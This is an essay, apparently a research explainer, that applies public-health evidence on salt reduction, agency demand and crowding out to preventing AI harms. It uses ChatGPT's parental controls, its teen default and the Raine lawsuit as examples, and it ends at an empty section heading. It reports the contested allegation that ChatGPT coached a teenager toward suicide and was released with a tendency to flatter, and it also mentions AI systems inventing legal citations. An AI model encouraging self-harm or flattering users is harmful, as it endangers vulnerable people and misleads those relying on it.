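# Individual Responsibility and Structural Regulation in Preventing AI Harms

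## What does it mean to rely on individuals, and what counts as a structural measure?

People can try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can rely on individuals to be careful, such as engineers who object when they notice a hazard and users who watch for bad output. Or they can change the conditions in which those individuals act, through default settings, legal liability and industry-wide rules. Public health researchers have compared these approaches for decades, mostly on diet, smoking and other everyday risks, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

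Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide at 16. His family sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alleging that the chatbot coached him toward suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times.

If the family is right about the replies, any of several things might have stopped them. An engineer testing the model might have noticed how it answered users in despair and pressed for a delay. A parent might have seen the conversations, or the boy might have recognised the danger and turned to someone else. A default, the setting that applies unless someone changes it, might have given every under-age account a more cautious chatbot. The prospect of a lawsuit might have made the company more careful before release,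 and a law might have required it to test the model on such conversations first.

The engineer, the parent and the boy would each have had to notice the danger, understand it and act. A measure is individual-focused if it works only when particular people do those things. Examples are ethics training, warnings and advice to parents. A structural measure changes the conditions everyone acts in, so that little depends on any one person's effort. Examples are defaults, liability (the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened) and advance rules (binding requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as a standard, a licence or a mandatory test).

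### Agency demand

The difference between relying on individuals and using structural measures is one of degree. In *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016) arrange public health measures along a continuum according to their "agency demand", which is how much of their own knowledge, willpower, effort, time and money people must use to benefit. Public health researchers call high-demand measures "agentic", a word that AI researchers use for software that carries out tasks on its own.

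Adams and colleagues' main example is folic acid, a vitamin that matters for women trying to conceive. A leaflet recommending supplements helps a woman only if she sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the tablets and takes them. If millers add folic acid to all commercial wheat flour, she only has to keep eating bread. Adams and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step. About 33 in 100 women would then complete all five steps (0.8⁵), compared with 80 in 100 if there were only one.

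OpenAI's parental controls depend on a similar series of steps. A parent has to know the controls exist and send an invitation, and the teenager has to accept it, according to OpenAI's instructions. The parent then has to find the right settings, which can be tricky for anyone unfamiliar with ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. The teenager can also unlink the accounts later, though the parent is notified. If a fifth of the remaining families dropped out at each of these five points (knowing, inviting, accepting, finding, staying linked), about two families in three would end up without the protection. The real losses could be much smaller or larger, and they would probably be uneven, since the resources that high-demand measures require tend to vary with social class.

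In August 2026 OpenAI added a measure that requires far less of families. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot with stricter protections. The company moves people into it, without any action by parent or child, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the software estimates age from signals such as conversation topics and time of day, and that OpenAI acknowledges it makes mistakes. It will therefore still miss some teenagers.

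Six possible measures against AI harms, from the highest agency demand to the lowest, might line up like this:

| Measure | What has to happen before it works |
|---|---|
| Ethics course for engineers | An engineer attends, remembers the lesson months later, recognises a hazard, speaks up and persuades a manager |
| Warning under the chat window | Each user reads it, believes it and checks the reply, every time |
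| Parental controls | Parent and teenager link their accounts; the parent finds the settings and chooses well |
| Liability | Injured people sue after the harm; companies expect this and take care beforehand |
| Protective default | The company builds it and switches it on; users do nothing |
| Licence | An authority examines a model before the company may release it; users do nothing |

Liability may look out of place so near the middle. It asks nothing of the teenager, but somebody has to work out what happened, find a lawyer and sue, and the threat deters a company only as far as it expects people to do so. (OpenAI has reason to expect it: Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints in one week of October.)

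This order is rough, and some of it is open to dispute. In *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework*, Garrott, Ogilvie and colleagues (2024) tried to define agency demand more exactly. Besides sorting measures by mechanism, they ask whether people must change their routine to encounter a measure, and whether they must be aware of it and engage with it to benefit. A default requires neither, while parental controls require both, at least of the parent. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" reaches users without any effort on their part but leaves the checking to them, which Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) criticize in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. By these two criteria, parental controls demand more than a warning, but a parent sets them up once, whereas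 a warning requires new effort at every reply.

Experts disagree about such placements too. Garrott and colleagues asked 22 experts to classify 53 diet and exercise measures, with two experts judging each measure. On two of the seven items they judged, the experts agreed no more often than chance. The researchers later reached better agreement among themselves by setting detailed rules in advance, but it would still be too strong to claim to know exactly where an AI measure falls on this scale.

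A measure's type is a poor guide to how much it relies on individuals. Britain's Healthy Start scheme gives low-income families vouchers for fruit, vegetables and milk, but to use them a family must register with a health professional's signature, shop, and know how to cook what it buys. A discount on healthy meals in a workplace canteen is also a financial measure, but the customer only has to pick the cheaper meal. Parental controls and the teen default differ in much the same way, although both are settings in one app.

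When a measure spares one person effort, that effort usually falls on someone else. If a manufacturer cuts the salt in its snacks, the people who eat them don't have to do anything, but the manufacturer may have a lot of work to do. OpenAI had to build software that estimates age before it could spare parents from declaring it. A licensing authority would need staff who can judge a model. "Low demand" therefore always means low demand on particular people, so it helps to specify whom.

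A high-demand measure can still be worth having. Adams and colleagues want low-demand measures to be the backbone of public health, but they accept that information is sometimes necessary and that the two kinds of measure may reinforce each other. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a proposal for teaching people to use AI better, similarly argues that good design won't stop some users from looking for flattery, and that even well-taught users will encounter systems built to win short-term approval.

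### Rose's two strategies

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, from a population strategy, which targets the causes that make a disease common and so lowers everyone's risk a little. The population strategy can prevent more cases while doing less for each person, because most cases may come from the many people at low risk. Younger mothers, for instance, have the lowest individual risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, yet in the figures Rose used, mothers under 30 had about half of all such children because there were so many of them. For a chatbot, the high-risk strategy would include alerting the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, while the population strategy would include making replies safer for all teenagers.

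Adams and colleagues treat whom a measure covers and how much it relies on individuals to act (its agency demand) as separate axes, and a measure can fall anywhere on either. A warning under every chat window covers the whole population but still depends on each user to read and act on it. Software that detects acute distress and switches to more careful replies covers only a few people at high risk and requires no action from them.

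### The i-frame and the s-frame

A third pair of terms comes from *The i-frame and the s-frame*, by the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the economist George Loewenstein (2023). The "i-frame" locates the source of social problems in individuals and the remedy in helping them choose better. The "s-frame" focuses on the system of rules, norms and institutions. Someone using the i-frame would see the distressed teenager as a case of misuse or inattentive parenting and recommend better AI education. Someone using the s-frame would ask what companies are allowed to release and what they gain by releasing it early. Chater and Loewenstein also argue that the i-frame suits corporations that oppose regulation, but the terms can be used without accepting that claim. They do not claim that s-frame policies are always better, since many fail and some backfire.

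Defaults can fall into different categories under these terms and under the scale of agency demand. Chater and Loewenstein list automatic enrolment in a pension as an i-frame measure because it leaves the pension system unchanged and lets people opt out. On the scale of agency demand, it is structural because a worker who does nothing ends up with a pension. Chater and Loewenstein admit that the boundary is blurred and that a default people don't notice can amount to a mandate.

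Still, they have a good reason for their choice, because a measure can require almost nothing of people and also change very little. In one large Swiss trial, over 85% of the individuals whose default was a more expensive green electricity tariff stayed on it for years. This had no direct effect on how the country's electricity was made, because suppliers mostly reassigned existing green power.

### Which individual?

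Debates about diet are mostly about one individual, the person who eats. With AI there are at least three levels, including the user and the engineer. Parents belong at the user level too. Garrott and colleagues call them "informal gatekeepers", people who must change their own behaviour before a measure can reach the child. Engineers, who build or test AI systems, may see hazards that no user could, but the firms they work for decide what to do about them.

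A firm can also be the individual when it acts alone among rivals. In the 1980s, as Chater and Loewenstein recount, American companies found that they could save a great deal by leaving employees to fund their own retirement. Once some had done so, competition pushed others to follow, whatever their executives privately thought. An AI company that holds back a model for further testing faces similar pressure, since it bears the cost of the delay while its competitors sell theirs. At this level, a voluntary commitment, meaning a company's public promise that no authority can enforce, is an individual-focused measure because it works only if that particular company keeps it.

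The same measure can therefore be structural at one level and individual-focused at another. For a 15-year-old with a ChatGPT account, the teen default is a condition of use that requires no effort from the teenager. At the industry level, it is one company's decision. OpenAI can reverse it, and it doesn't apply to teenagers who use a competitor's chatbot. A law requiring every company to set such a default would be structural at both levels.

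The word "developer" obscures this distinction because it can mean a person or a firm. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* uses it for an OpenAI employee, while law and policy writing often uses it for the company. "Developers should test for this" can therefore be an appeal to an individual's conscience or a duty on an organisation that has a budget and can postpone a launch. These measures have different prospects, and the terms "engineer" and "AI company" keep them distinct. Both differ from a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work, such as a school that gives its pupils a tutor built on another firm's model.

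Some structural measures are meant to make individual effort effective. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons about AI from past technological disasters, mentions the protected reporting of hazards in aviation and medicine. Incentives in those fields make it safe for a person to report a problem and mean that the report has consequences for the organisation. Someone still has to notice the hazard, but reporting it takes much less courage.

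### Blame and prevention

The two sides in the Raine case disagree about who is to blame. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers argue the boy broke the terms of use, deliberately got around the safety filters and disguised his intentions. The family responds that the company released the GPT-4o model despite concerns about its safety and tendency to flatter.

A verdict would leave open which measure would protect the next teenager. If the court accepts OpenAI's account in full, a chatbot referred a boy to help more than 100 times and he still died, which is a reason to doubt that referrals and terms of use are enough for someone in that state. If it accepts the family's account, the company is at fault, but it is still unclear whether damages, a default or a mandatory test would do most to prevent another such death. In *The Case Against Personal Responsibility*, Chater and Loewenstein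 recommend shifting from asking "Who's at fault?" to asking "How is this set up?"

People can ask the second question without excusing anyone. Maitra and colleagues think that courts have rightly penalised lawyers for citing falsehoods that an AI system made up, because checking sources is a lawyer's professional duty. They also cite a 2025 finding that AI assistants confidently misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Even if newer systems err less often, penalising one careless lawyer does not change the tool that the next lawyer will use.

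Blame is also an unreliable guide to prevention because it is often misplaced or hard to assign. An article on AIhub describes both problems. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is the position that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands" arises when responsibility in a complex organisation is spread over so many people that nobody seems accountable. A company that dismisses the person in the crumple zone may leave the cause of the failure in place. Where many people were involved, a default or a rule set in advance can still work, since neither requires anyone to find a culprit first. Liability is the exception, because it prevents harm only through decisions about who must pay for it.

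## What does public health show when the two approaches are compared?

Public health researchers have long argued that the less individual effort a measure requires, the more illness it prevents. Simple arithmetic and dozens of studies, mostly on diet, support this idea, but the studies support it less firmly than the researchers' own summaries suggest. The largest improvements have come in countries that used individual and structural measures together.

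### How small losses multiply

In the folic acid example from Adams and colleagues, a fifth of the remaining women drop out at each step. Of 100 women, 80 see the leaflet, 64 read it, 51 understand it, 41 buy the tablets and 33 take them. The result is poor because the losses multiply, even though no single step goes badly. In general, if a share p of people complete each of n steps, a share pⁿ complete them all.

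This is why a better leaflet achieves so little. If a designer made the text clearer, so that the share of readers who fail to understand it fell from a fifth to a tenth, the number of women who take the tablets would rise from 33 to 37. Cutting the steps from five to two would raise it to 64.

However, the model treats the steps as independent. A woman who reads a health leaflet is probably more likely than average to buy the tablets, so the later losses may be smaller than in the model. The model also counts how many people a measure reaches but ignores how much each of them gains. A measure that few people complete can still do a lot for those few, which matters when comparing ways to reduce salt.

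The losses also tend to fall hardest on poorer people, because each step depends on resources that better-off people have more of. Adams and colleagues note, for example, that people with better health literacy understand health messages more easily, and that richer parents can more easily afford healthy food, have more time to find and prepare it, and may have more ways of resisting a child who pesters them for sweets.

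Even a small advantage at each step multiplies over several steps, just as losses do. If better-off women dropped out at a rate of 10% per step and poorer women at 30%, a one-step measure would reach 90 in 100 better-off women and 70 in 100 poorer women, while a five-step measure would reach 59 and 17. Better-off women would be 1.3 times as likely as poorer women to benefit from the one-step measure and 3.5 times as likely to benefit from the five-step one. Consistent with this, research cited by Adams and colleagues found that information campaigns widened social inequalities in women's folate levels more than adding folic acid to food did.

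### What reduces salt intake?

Salt is a good test of the argument because governments have tried almost every kind of measure to reduce how much people eat, and researchers can check the results by testing urine. Adults in rich countries eat about 10 grams a day or more, at least twice the maximum that the World Health Organization recommends. Over 70% of that salt is already in processed food when they buy it.

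Hyseni, Elliot-Green and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 papers in *Systematic review of dietary salt reduction policies*. Of these, 49 reported results from trials, surveys and national programmes, and 21 used models to predict the effects of policies. The researchers sorted the measures into nine types, from advice for individuals to taxes and strategies that combine several measures. In their list, "reformulation" means that manufacturers change their recipes, either because the law requires it (mandatory) or because they have agreed to (voluntary).

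| Measure | Typical change in salt intake (grams a day) | Where the figure mainly comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-component strategies | −4 (Finland, Japan), −3 (Turkey), −1.4 (UK) | National surveys, years or decades apart |
| Long-term advice to individuals | −2 | Randomised trials |
| Mandatory reformulation | −1.45 | Models |
| Voluntary reformulation | −0.8 | Models |
| School programmes | −0.7 | Trials |
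| Short-term advice to individuals | −0.6 | Trials |
| Labelling | −0.4 | Models and two weak studies |
| Tax | −0.3 | Models |
| Community counselling | −0.3 | Trials |
| Media campaigns | −0.1 | Models |
| Worksite programmes | +0.5 | Trials with conflicting results |

Hyseni and colleagues interpret these figures as an "effectiveness hierarchy", with structural measures generally above individual-focused ones. The hierarchy fits some of the figures well but not others. For example, it fits the finding that mandatory reformulation, which requires no action from the people who eat the food, has more than ten times the effect of a media campaign.

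A tax changes conditions for everyone, yet it barely reduces salt intake in most of the models. Salt is cheap, so in an American model a tax that raised the price of salty food by 40% cut consumption by only 6%. A tax also works only if shoppers respond to the price. Garrott and colleagues classify a tax on sugary drinks as a measure that people must notice and engage with.

These figures for taxes are mostly predictions. *A Systematic Review of Salt Reduction Initiatives Around the World* found that only five of the 96 national programmes in 2019 included a salt tax. The predictions also conflict. A New Zealand model in Hyseni and colleagues' review ranked a salt tax first among the measures it compared, well ahead of mandatory reformulation.

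Advice, by contrast, demands a lot of people, and it worked very well in trials. One meta-analysis (a study that pools several trials) found a fall of 1.8 grams a day after up to 18 months of dietary advice, and another found a fall of 2 grams that lasted for up to five years. That is more than any single structural measure in the table achieves. However, the people in these trials had agreed to take part and received more support than a health service could give everyone.

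If one adult in twenty received such advice and cut 2 grams, the national average would fall by only 0.1 grams, the same as for a media campaign. In an Australian model, dietary advice prevented less than 0.5% of the heart disease and stroke burden that excess salt causes, while mandatory limits on the salt in bread, margarine and cereals prevented 18%. This is the advantage that Rose saw in population strategies.

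Education can achieve more where people control the salt themselves. In a Chinese trial that Hyseni and colleagues rate as good, schools taught children about salt, and the adults in their families then ate 2.9 grams a day less than those in the comparison group. One likely reason is that Chinese families add much of their salt while cooking. In Britain, manufacturers add about 80% of the salt that people eat and households only about 15%, so households can cut much less of it themselves. How well an individual-focused measure works therefore depends partly on whether it targets the people who control the cause.

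### Combinations and weak evidence

The largest falls in the table all came from strategies that combined several measures. Finland used media campaigns, mandatory labels and voluntary reformulation, and between 1979 and 2007 men's average salt intake fell from 13 to 8.3 grams a day and women's from 11 to 7. Japan's long decline began with a public education campaign in the 1960s. Both strategies included individual-focused measures, but it is hard to say how much these contributed. Some of their effect may have come through manufacturers, since labels put pressure on companies to reformulate as well as informing shoppers.

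Comparing a fall in salt intake over three decades with the result of a one-year trial would be unfair, because diets change for many reasons over that long a period. Hyseni and colleagues admit that a policy can look more effective than it was if salt intake was already falling. An early Finnish project that combined education with reformulation had no significant effect after three years.

Combining measures doesn't guarantee success. The Australian state of Victoria used advertising, media debate and work with the food industry to reduce salt intake. *Outcomes of a state-wide salt reduction initiative in adults living in Victoria* reports that the average amount of salt in adults' urine was about 7.8 grams a day at the start and 7.7 grams in 2020, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surveys included only 339 people at the start and 211 in 2020, so they could have missed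 a small effect.

Several other figures in the table are also less reliable than they look. The increase for worksite programmes matches the result of a single American trial of a low-fat vegan diet, in which salt intake rose slightly more in the diet group than in the comparison group. The other two workplace programmes in the review reduced salt intake by a net 1.2 and 3.9 grams. The figure for labelling matches the result of a Spanish trial that compared two label designs, so it doesn't measure how much better either is than no label.

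The gap between mandatory and voluntary reformulation needs the most care because it bears directly on whether companies should face binding rules. The review includes a model of salt intake in England by Gillespie and colleagues. In that model, a legal requirement lowers intake by 1.45 grams a day if it removes 30% of the salt from food and by 0.48 grams if it removes 10%. Voluntary reformulation also lowers intake by 0.48 grams. The law lowers intake more only on the assumption that it would make companies remove three times as much salt. That may well be true, but the model doesn't test it.

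South Africa now provides some direct evidence on mandatory salt limits, which it began enforcing for selected processed foods in June 2016. *Systematic Review on the Impact of Salt-Reduction Initiatives by Socioeconomic Position* (Contreras Navarro, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 668 young adults there in which salt intake in the lowest socioeconomic groups fell by 1.9 grams a day. The study was observational, so other changes in diet may have contributed, but the fall was at least as large as the models predicted.

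Hyseni and colleagues did not calculate pooled averages for each type of measure because the studies were too different. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, rated the data on national salt-reduction programmes as very low quality, mainly because governments can rarely run controlled experiments on whole countries. It still judged programmes most promising when they had several parts, including structural ones.

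*Review of behaviour change interventions to reduce population salt intake* found that 19 of 22 studies of education and awareness campaigns reported statistically significant results. Supporters of education can cite this count, but it doesn't show how large the effects were, and some of the studies may have measured changes in behaviour, such as adding less salt at the table, rather than salt intake.

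I trust the two ends of the hierarchy more than the middle. Changing the recipe of foods that nearly everyone eats almost certainly does more for public health in a rich country than a media campaign alone. It is much less clear whether labels do more than taxes, or how much a legal limit adds to a well-enforced agreement.

### England's Responsibility Deal

A 2011 policy change in England offers some evidence on agreements with industry. It was a natural experiment, meaning researchers could compare outcomes before and after a change they had not arranged.

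*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the Food Standards Agency, a public body, set out in 2003 to cut average salt intake from 9.5 to 6 grams a day by 2010. In 2006 the agency published targets for 85 types of food. It also ran a public education campaign, tracked the salt content of products in a database and used repeated urine surveys to check whether people were eating less salt. Between 2004 and 2011 the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%. By 2011 average intake had fallen by about 15%, to 8.1 grams a day, though this was still well short of the goal.

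No law required companies to meet the targets. *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* calls the programme a voluntary collaboration and gives much of the credit for it to a campaign group, Consensus Action on Salt and Health. According to *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns*, the programme worked because close monitoring and political pressure made companies keep their promises, with help from media campaigns and food labels.

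In 2011 the government replaced this programme with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership with industry built on voluntary pledges. Companies gained more freedom to set their own targets and monitor their own progress, with less independent scrutiny. Consumers did not have to do anything under either arrangement, but the Deal relied more on each company's goodwill. How much depends on goodwill is also the main question about AI companies' voluntary commitments.

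*Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a policy starts with the trend afterwards. Between 2003 and 2010, men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. After the Deal began, the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. If the earlier trend had continued, by 2018 men would have been eating roughly 0.6 grams a day less than they were, and women about 0.35 grams less.

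Laverty and colleagues then used a simulation to estimate that the Deal led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They put the cost at about £160 million by 2018, rising to £970 million by 2025 if the Deal continued unchanged.

Other scientists were more confident about the slowdown than about its consequences. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, the physiologist Alun Hughes called the work good quality but pointed out that nobody can verify whether salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate. The surveys were also fairly small and tested different people each time. The nutritionist Tom Sanders, who has worked as a consultant to food companies, thought the estimated health benefits were extraordinarily high for such a modest difference in salt. He suggested that another reason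 for the slowdown is that many people dislike food without salt. Manufacturers may have made the easy cuts first and then found it harder to sell food with even less salt.

That explanation is plausible, and Laverty and colleagues can't rule it out because they compared England only with its own past. A later figure does suggest that progress had more or less stopped. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites a reduction of 1.0 grams a day between 2000 and 2018, less than the 1.4 grams that earlier surveys had found by 2011, although differences in method may explain some of the gap.

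I think that weaker scrutiny probably slowed the decline, but by an unknown amount, and that the disease estimates are much less certain. The episode also gives only limited support to binding rules, since England's better years came under a voluntary programme and the 2011 change was in who set the targets and who checked them.

### Who benefits?

The attrition model predicts that high-demand measures will help better-off people most. Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, which brings together the findings of 35 systematic reviews. They concluded that welfare payments, housing support and legislation reduced health inequities most consistently, while education and behaviour programmes could widen them unless adapted for disadvantaged people.

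Some of their examples fit the model closely. Higher-status workers felt healthier after workplace health programmes, but lower-status workers did not. People on low incomes were less likely to enrol in courses on managing a long-term illness, and less likely to finish if they did enrol. Courses designed for poorer patients, however, brought significant clinical improvements. When governments cut what patients pay for prescriptions, more people took their medicines as directed, and the gains were largest among low-income and minority patients.

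The overall conclusion is less secure than these examples suggest. Hayre and colleagues rated only three of the 35 reviews as high quality and 16 as low or critically low. Several of the reviews of welfare payments didn't compare effects between social groups, so they can show that the payments helped poor families but not how much they narrowed the gap between groups. Hayre and colleagues also sorted the measures using a pyramid based on the assumption that low-demand measures reach more people. Every case of widening inequality that they identified involved a high-demand measure, but most reviews of such measures found no widening.

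Nutri-Score, a label that sums up a food's nutritional quality in a single grade, improved disadvantaged shoppers' choices more than other people's, whereas more complicated labels sometimes led low-income men to choose worse food. The attrition model would predict this, since a simple grade removes most of the work of understanding a label.

Garrott and colleagues tested the theory more directly. They classified the components of 31 diet and exercise measures by agency demand and compared their results. Agency demand appeared to be related to equity but not to effectiveness. Measures that aimed to change people's knowledge or attitudes often widened inequalities, yet measures of nearly every kind tended to improve diets.

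This is awkward for the claim that low-demand measures work better, especially as Adams was one of the researchers. But they recorded only whether each measure had a significant effect and in which direction, so a small benefit counted the same as a large one. They also had few low-demand measures to study. Of the 115 combinations of component and target group that they could fully classify, only 18 could benefit people who took no notice of them.

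The evidence on salt is similarly mixed. Contreras Navarro and colleagues found only eight studies that reported results by social position. In one, Britain's national programme lowered average intake by 0.9 grams a day, but the gap between social groups stayed the same. In New Mexico, cooking classes reduced sodium intake only in the highest-income group, which fits the attrition model. A programme in India gave families measuring spoons and other kitchen aids and sent them advice by phone and online. There, though, salt intake fell more in the poorest group, by 7.5%, than in the richest, where the programme cut it by only 1%. Overall, the evidence suggests that low-demand measures are less likely to widen a gap, but not that they close it.

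### Smoke-free laws

Laws against smoking in public places are a useful test outside diet. They protect non-smokers in a bar without any effort from them. Nanninga and colleagues, whose review is among those that Hayre and colleagues cover, looked at how children's exposure to second-hand smoke changed at home, where these laws don't apply. It fell by 28%, with a plausible range of 17% to 38%, although smokers might have been expected to smoke more at home once they could no longer smoke in public.

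The 28% is an average of 15 studies with very different results, and almost none of that variation looks like chance. Only one of the studies compared social groups, and it found that children benefited only in households with higher-skilled occupations. One study is limited evidence, but the result makes sense. The law protects everyone in a bar whatever any one person decides, while a child's protection at home still depends on a parent choosing to smoke outside. For the child, the law therefore works more like an individual-focused measure.

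### Does this limit free choice?

Critics often object that structural measures take decisions away from people. Adams and colleagues reply that few people choose their food freely, because habit, price, local shops and social norms all shape what they eat. Many low-income parents know that fruit and vegetables matter for their children but struggle to afford them. A subsidy requires little of these parents and gives them options they didn't have before.

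The fact that advertising and prices already influence people is a good reply to anyone who treats every structural measure as a restriction, but it doesn't justify a government removing whatever options it likes. Measures also differ in how much they take away. Lobstein and Gabrijelčič (2024), in *A policy assessment tool to identify causes of inequities*, describe a "ladder" of interventions from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which rises from giving information, through enabling, guiding and restricting choice, to eliminating it. They also point out that some measures make the healthy option easier or cheaper without removing any existing option.

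A measure's place on this ladder is separate from how much effort it saves people. Reducing the salt in bread restricts people's freedom only slightly, because anyone who misses the salt can add it back. Fortified flour is harder to avoid, and it reaches many people who will never need the extra folic acid. A smoking ban removes an option from smokers, but its main justification is that their smoke harms other people. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that people can't easily undo and that protect them only from themselves.

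Adams and colleagues also dispute the common belief that the public won't accept low-demand measures. People's views depend partly on how far a measure intrudes on their lives, but also on how serious they think the problem is, whether they expect the measure to work and how familiar it is. In England, public acceptance of the smoking ban grew after it came into force. People may have seen the benefits or simply got used to the ban, but either way, opposition to a measure before it starts doesn't reliably predict what people will think of it later.

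## Does stressing personal responsibility weaken support for regulation?

Finland and Japan, which cut their salt intake most, combined education with structural measures. That would be harder to do if telling people to take care of themselves made them less willing to support regulation, a suspected effect that researchers call crowding out. It has appeared repeatedly in experiments where people choose between hypothetical policies, but several studies that looked for it in other ways found little or no effect.

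### Three separate claims

The best-known warning about crowding out comes from Chater and Loewenstein, who spent about two decades looking for ways to help people lose weight, save more and use less energy before growing disillusioned. They argue that measures aimed at individuals have small effects, that attention to those measures weakens support for structural ones, and that companies opposed to regulation promote individual measures for that reason.

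The claim that such measures have small effects rests partly on trials by American government teams, in which the measures achieved much less than academic journals had suggested. *The Clever Corporate Sleight of Hand That Keeps Individuals Guilty*, Chater and Loewenstein's summary of their 2026 book *It's on You*, calls the focus on individual behaviour appealing but largely ineffective.

Psychology offers several reasons why stressing personal responsibility might weaken support for regulation. People tend to hold one explanation of a problem in mind at a time. They also treat responsibility as a fixed quantity, so the more they blame careless consumers, the less they blame manufacturers. And someone who has taken even a small step against a danger may worry about it less. The psychologist Elke Weber found that American farmers who had adapted their methods to climate change were less supportive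 of government climate policy, although those farmers may have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

Officials and researchers have limited time, so work on individual behaviour could crowd out work on regulation even if public opinion doesn't change. The demand for trial evidence adds to the problem, because a government can easily send two versions of a tax letter to thousands of randomly chosen people but can rarely run two tax systems side by side. If officials trust only randomised trials, they will end up improving the letters rather than the tax system.

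Each of the three claims could be true without the others. For example, a company might pay for a campaign about personal responsibility in the hope of avoiding regulation, but the campaign might not have that effect.

### The anti-litter advertisement

In a 1971 American television advertisement, an actor in Native American dress paddles a canoe through increasingly dirty water and walks up to a busy road, where a passenger throws a paper bag out of a car. The advertisement ends with the words "People start pollution. People can stop it." It was part of the Keep America Beautiful campaign. Drinks and packaging companies, including the American Can Company and the Owens-Illinois Glass Company, conceived and paid for the campaign, and Coca-Cola joined later.

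Meanwhile, as Chater and Loewenstein recount, industry lobbied against bans on plastic bags and against rules that would make producers pay for their packaging waste. Ten American states passed laws that stop their cities from banning bags. Yet such bans can work very well. After San José, California, introduced one, the number of plastic bags in its storm drains fell by 89%.

This is good evidence that the companies preferred a debate about litterers to one about packaging, but much weaker evidence that the advertisement changed the debate. Chater and Loewenstein don't show that viewers became less willing to support packaging laws, and they attribute the ten state laws to lobbying, which can succeed whatever the public thinks.

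BP's promotion of the personal "carbon footprint" raises the same problem. Nearly 300,000 people completed the oil company's footprint calculator in 2004, and campaigners and government agencies then built their own. Researchers need experiments to find out whether any of this reduced people's support for policies such as a carbon tax.

### Experiments that found crowding out

Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho published six such experiments in 2019. They described two climate policies to Americans, most of them recruited online. One was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The other was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. It would give electricity customers a renewable tariff unless they opted out.

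Participants then imagined that they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers varied which policy people decided on first. They also tested pensions, using automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan as the nudge and an expansion of Social Security, the American state pension, as the structural measure.

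| Structural measure | People compared | Support without a nudge, or before one | Support with a nudge, or after one | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed, repeated | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, with a pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
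| Carbon tax, order varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social Security, order varied | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| Carbon tax, policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social Security, policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell by between 8 and 19 percentage points in all nine comparisons that used a nudge on the same problem. Four of the drops could individually be due to chance, but a drop in all nine is hard to attribute to chance. The average effect across the climate experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, which is between "small" and "medium" by the usual convention.

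The pension nudge in the fifth row tested another explanation, that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. If they did, any nudge would have lowered support for the tax, but this one made no difference. Expertise did not prevent the drop in support. The policy graduates were alumni of a public policy school, and more than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

Some of the fall in support for the tax may be reasonable, since a cheap measure that deals with part of a problem reduces the need for a tax. But participants generally thought the nudge was at least as effective as the tax, which is badly wrong. In the final experiment, 72% supported the tax when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% did when they instead pointed out that the revenue could be used to lower other taxes. Neither explanation significantly changed support for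 the nudge. People seem to have hoped that the cheap policy would make the expensive one unnecessary, and they readily gave up that hope when corrected.

*Costly Distractions*, a later paper by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, reports five experiments in which people read about either individual or structural measures and then proposed their own. Those who had read about individual measures proposed more individual measures, held individuals more responsible and rated structural measures as less effective. They were also more inclined to support charities that educate people than charities that lobby for reform.

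Other teams have found similar effects. In Japan, households asked to list their energy-saving actions were less supportive of a carbon tax. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports crowding out in the agricultural sector among people who had just thought about low-cost measures of their own. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires and how to fix it* (2025) describes an experiment that taught people which lifestyle changes reduce emissions most. Participants became more committed to making those changes, but when the material covered only personal behaviour, they became less likely to commit to voting or demonstrating.

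### Studies that did not find it

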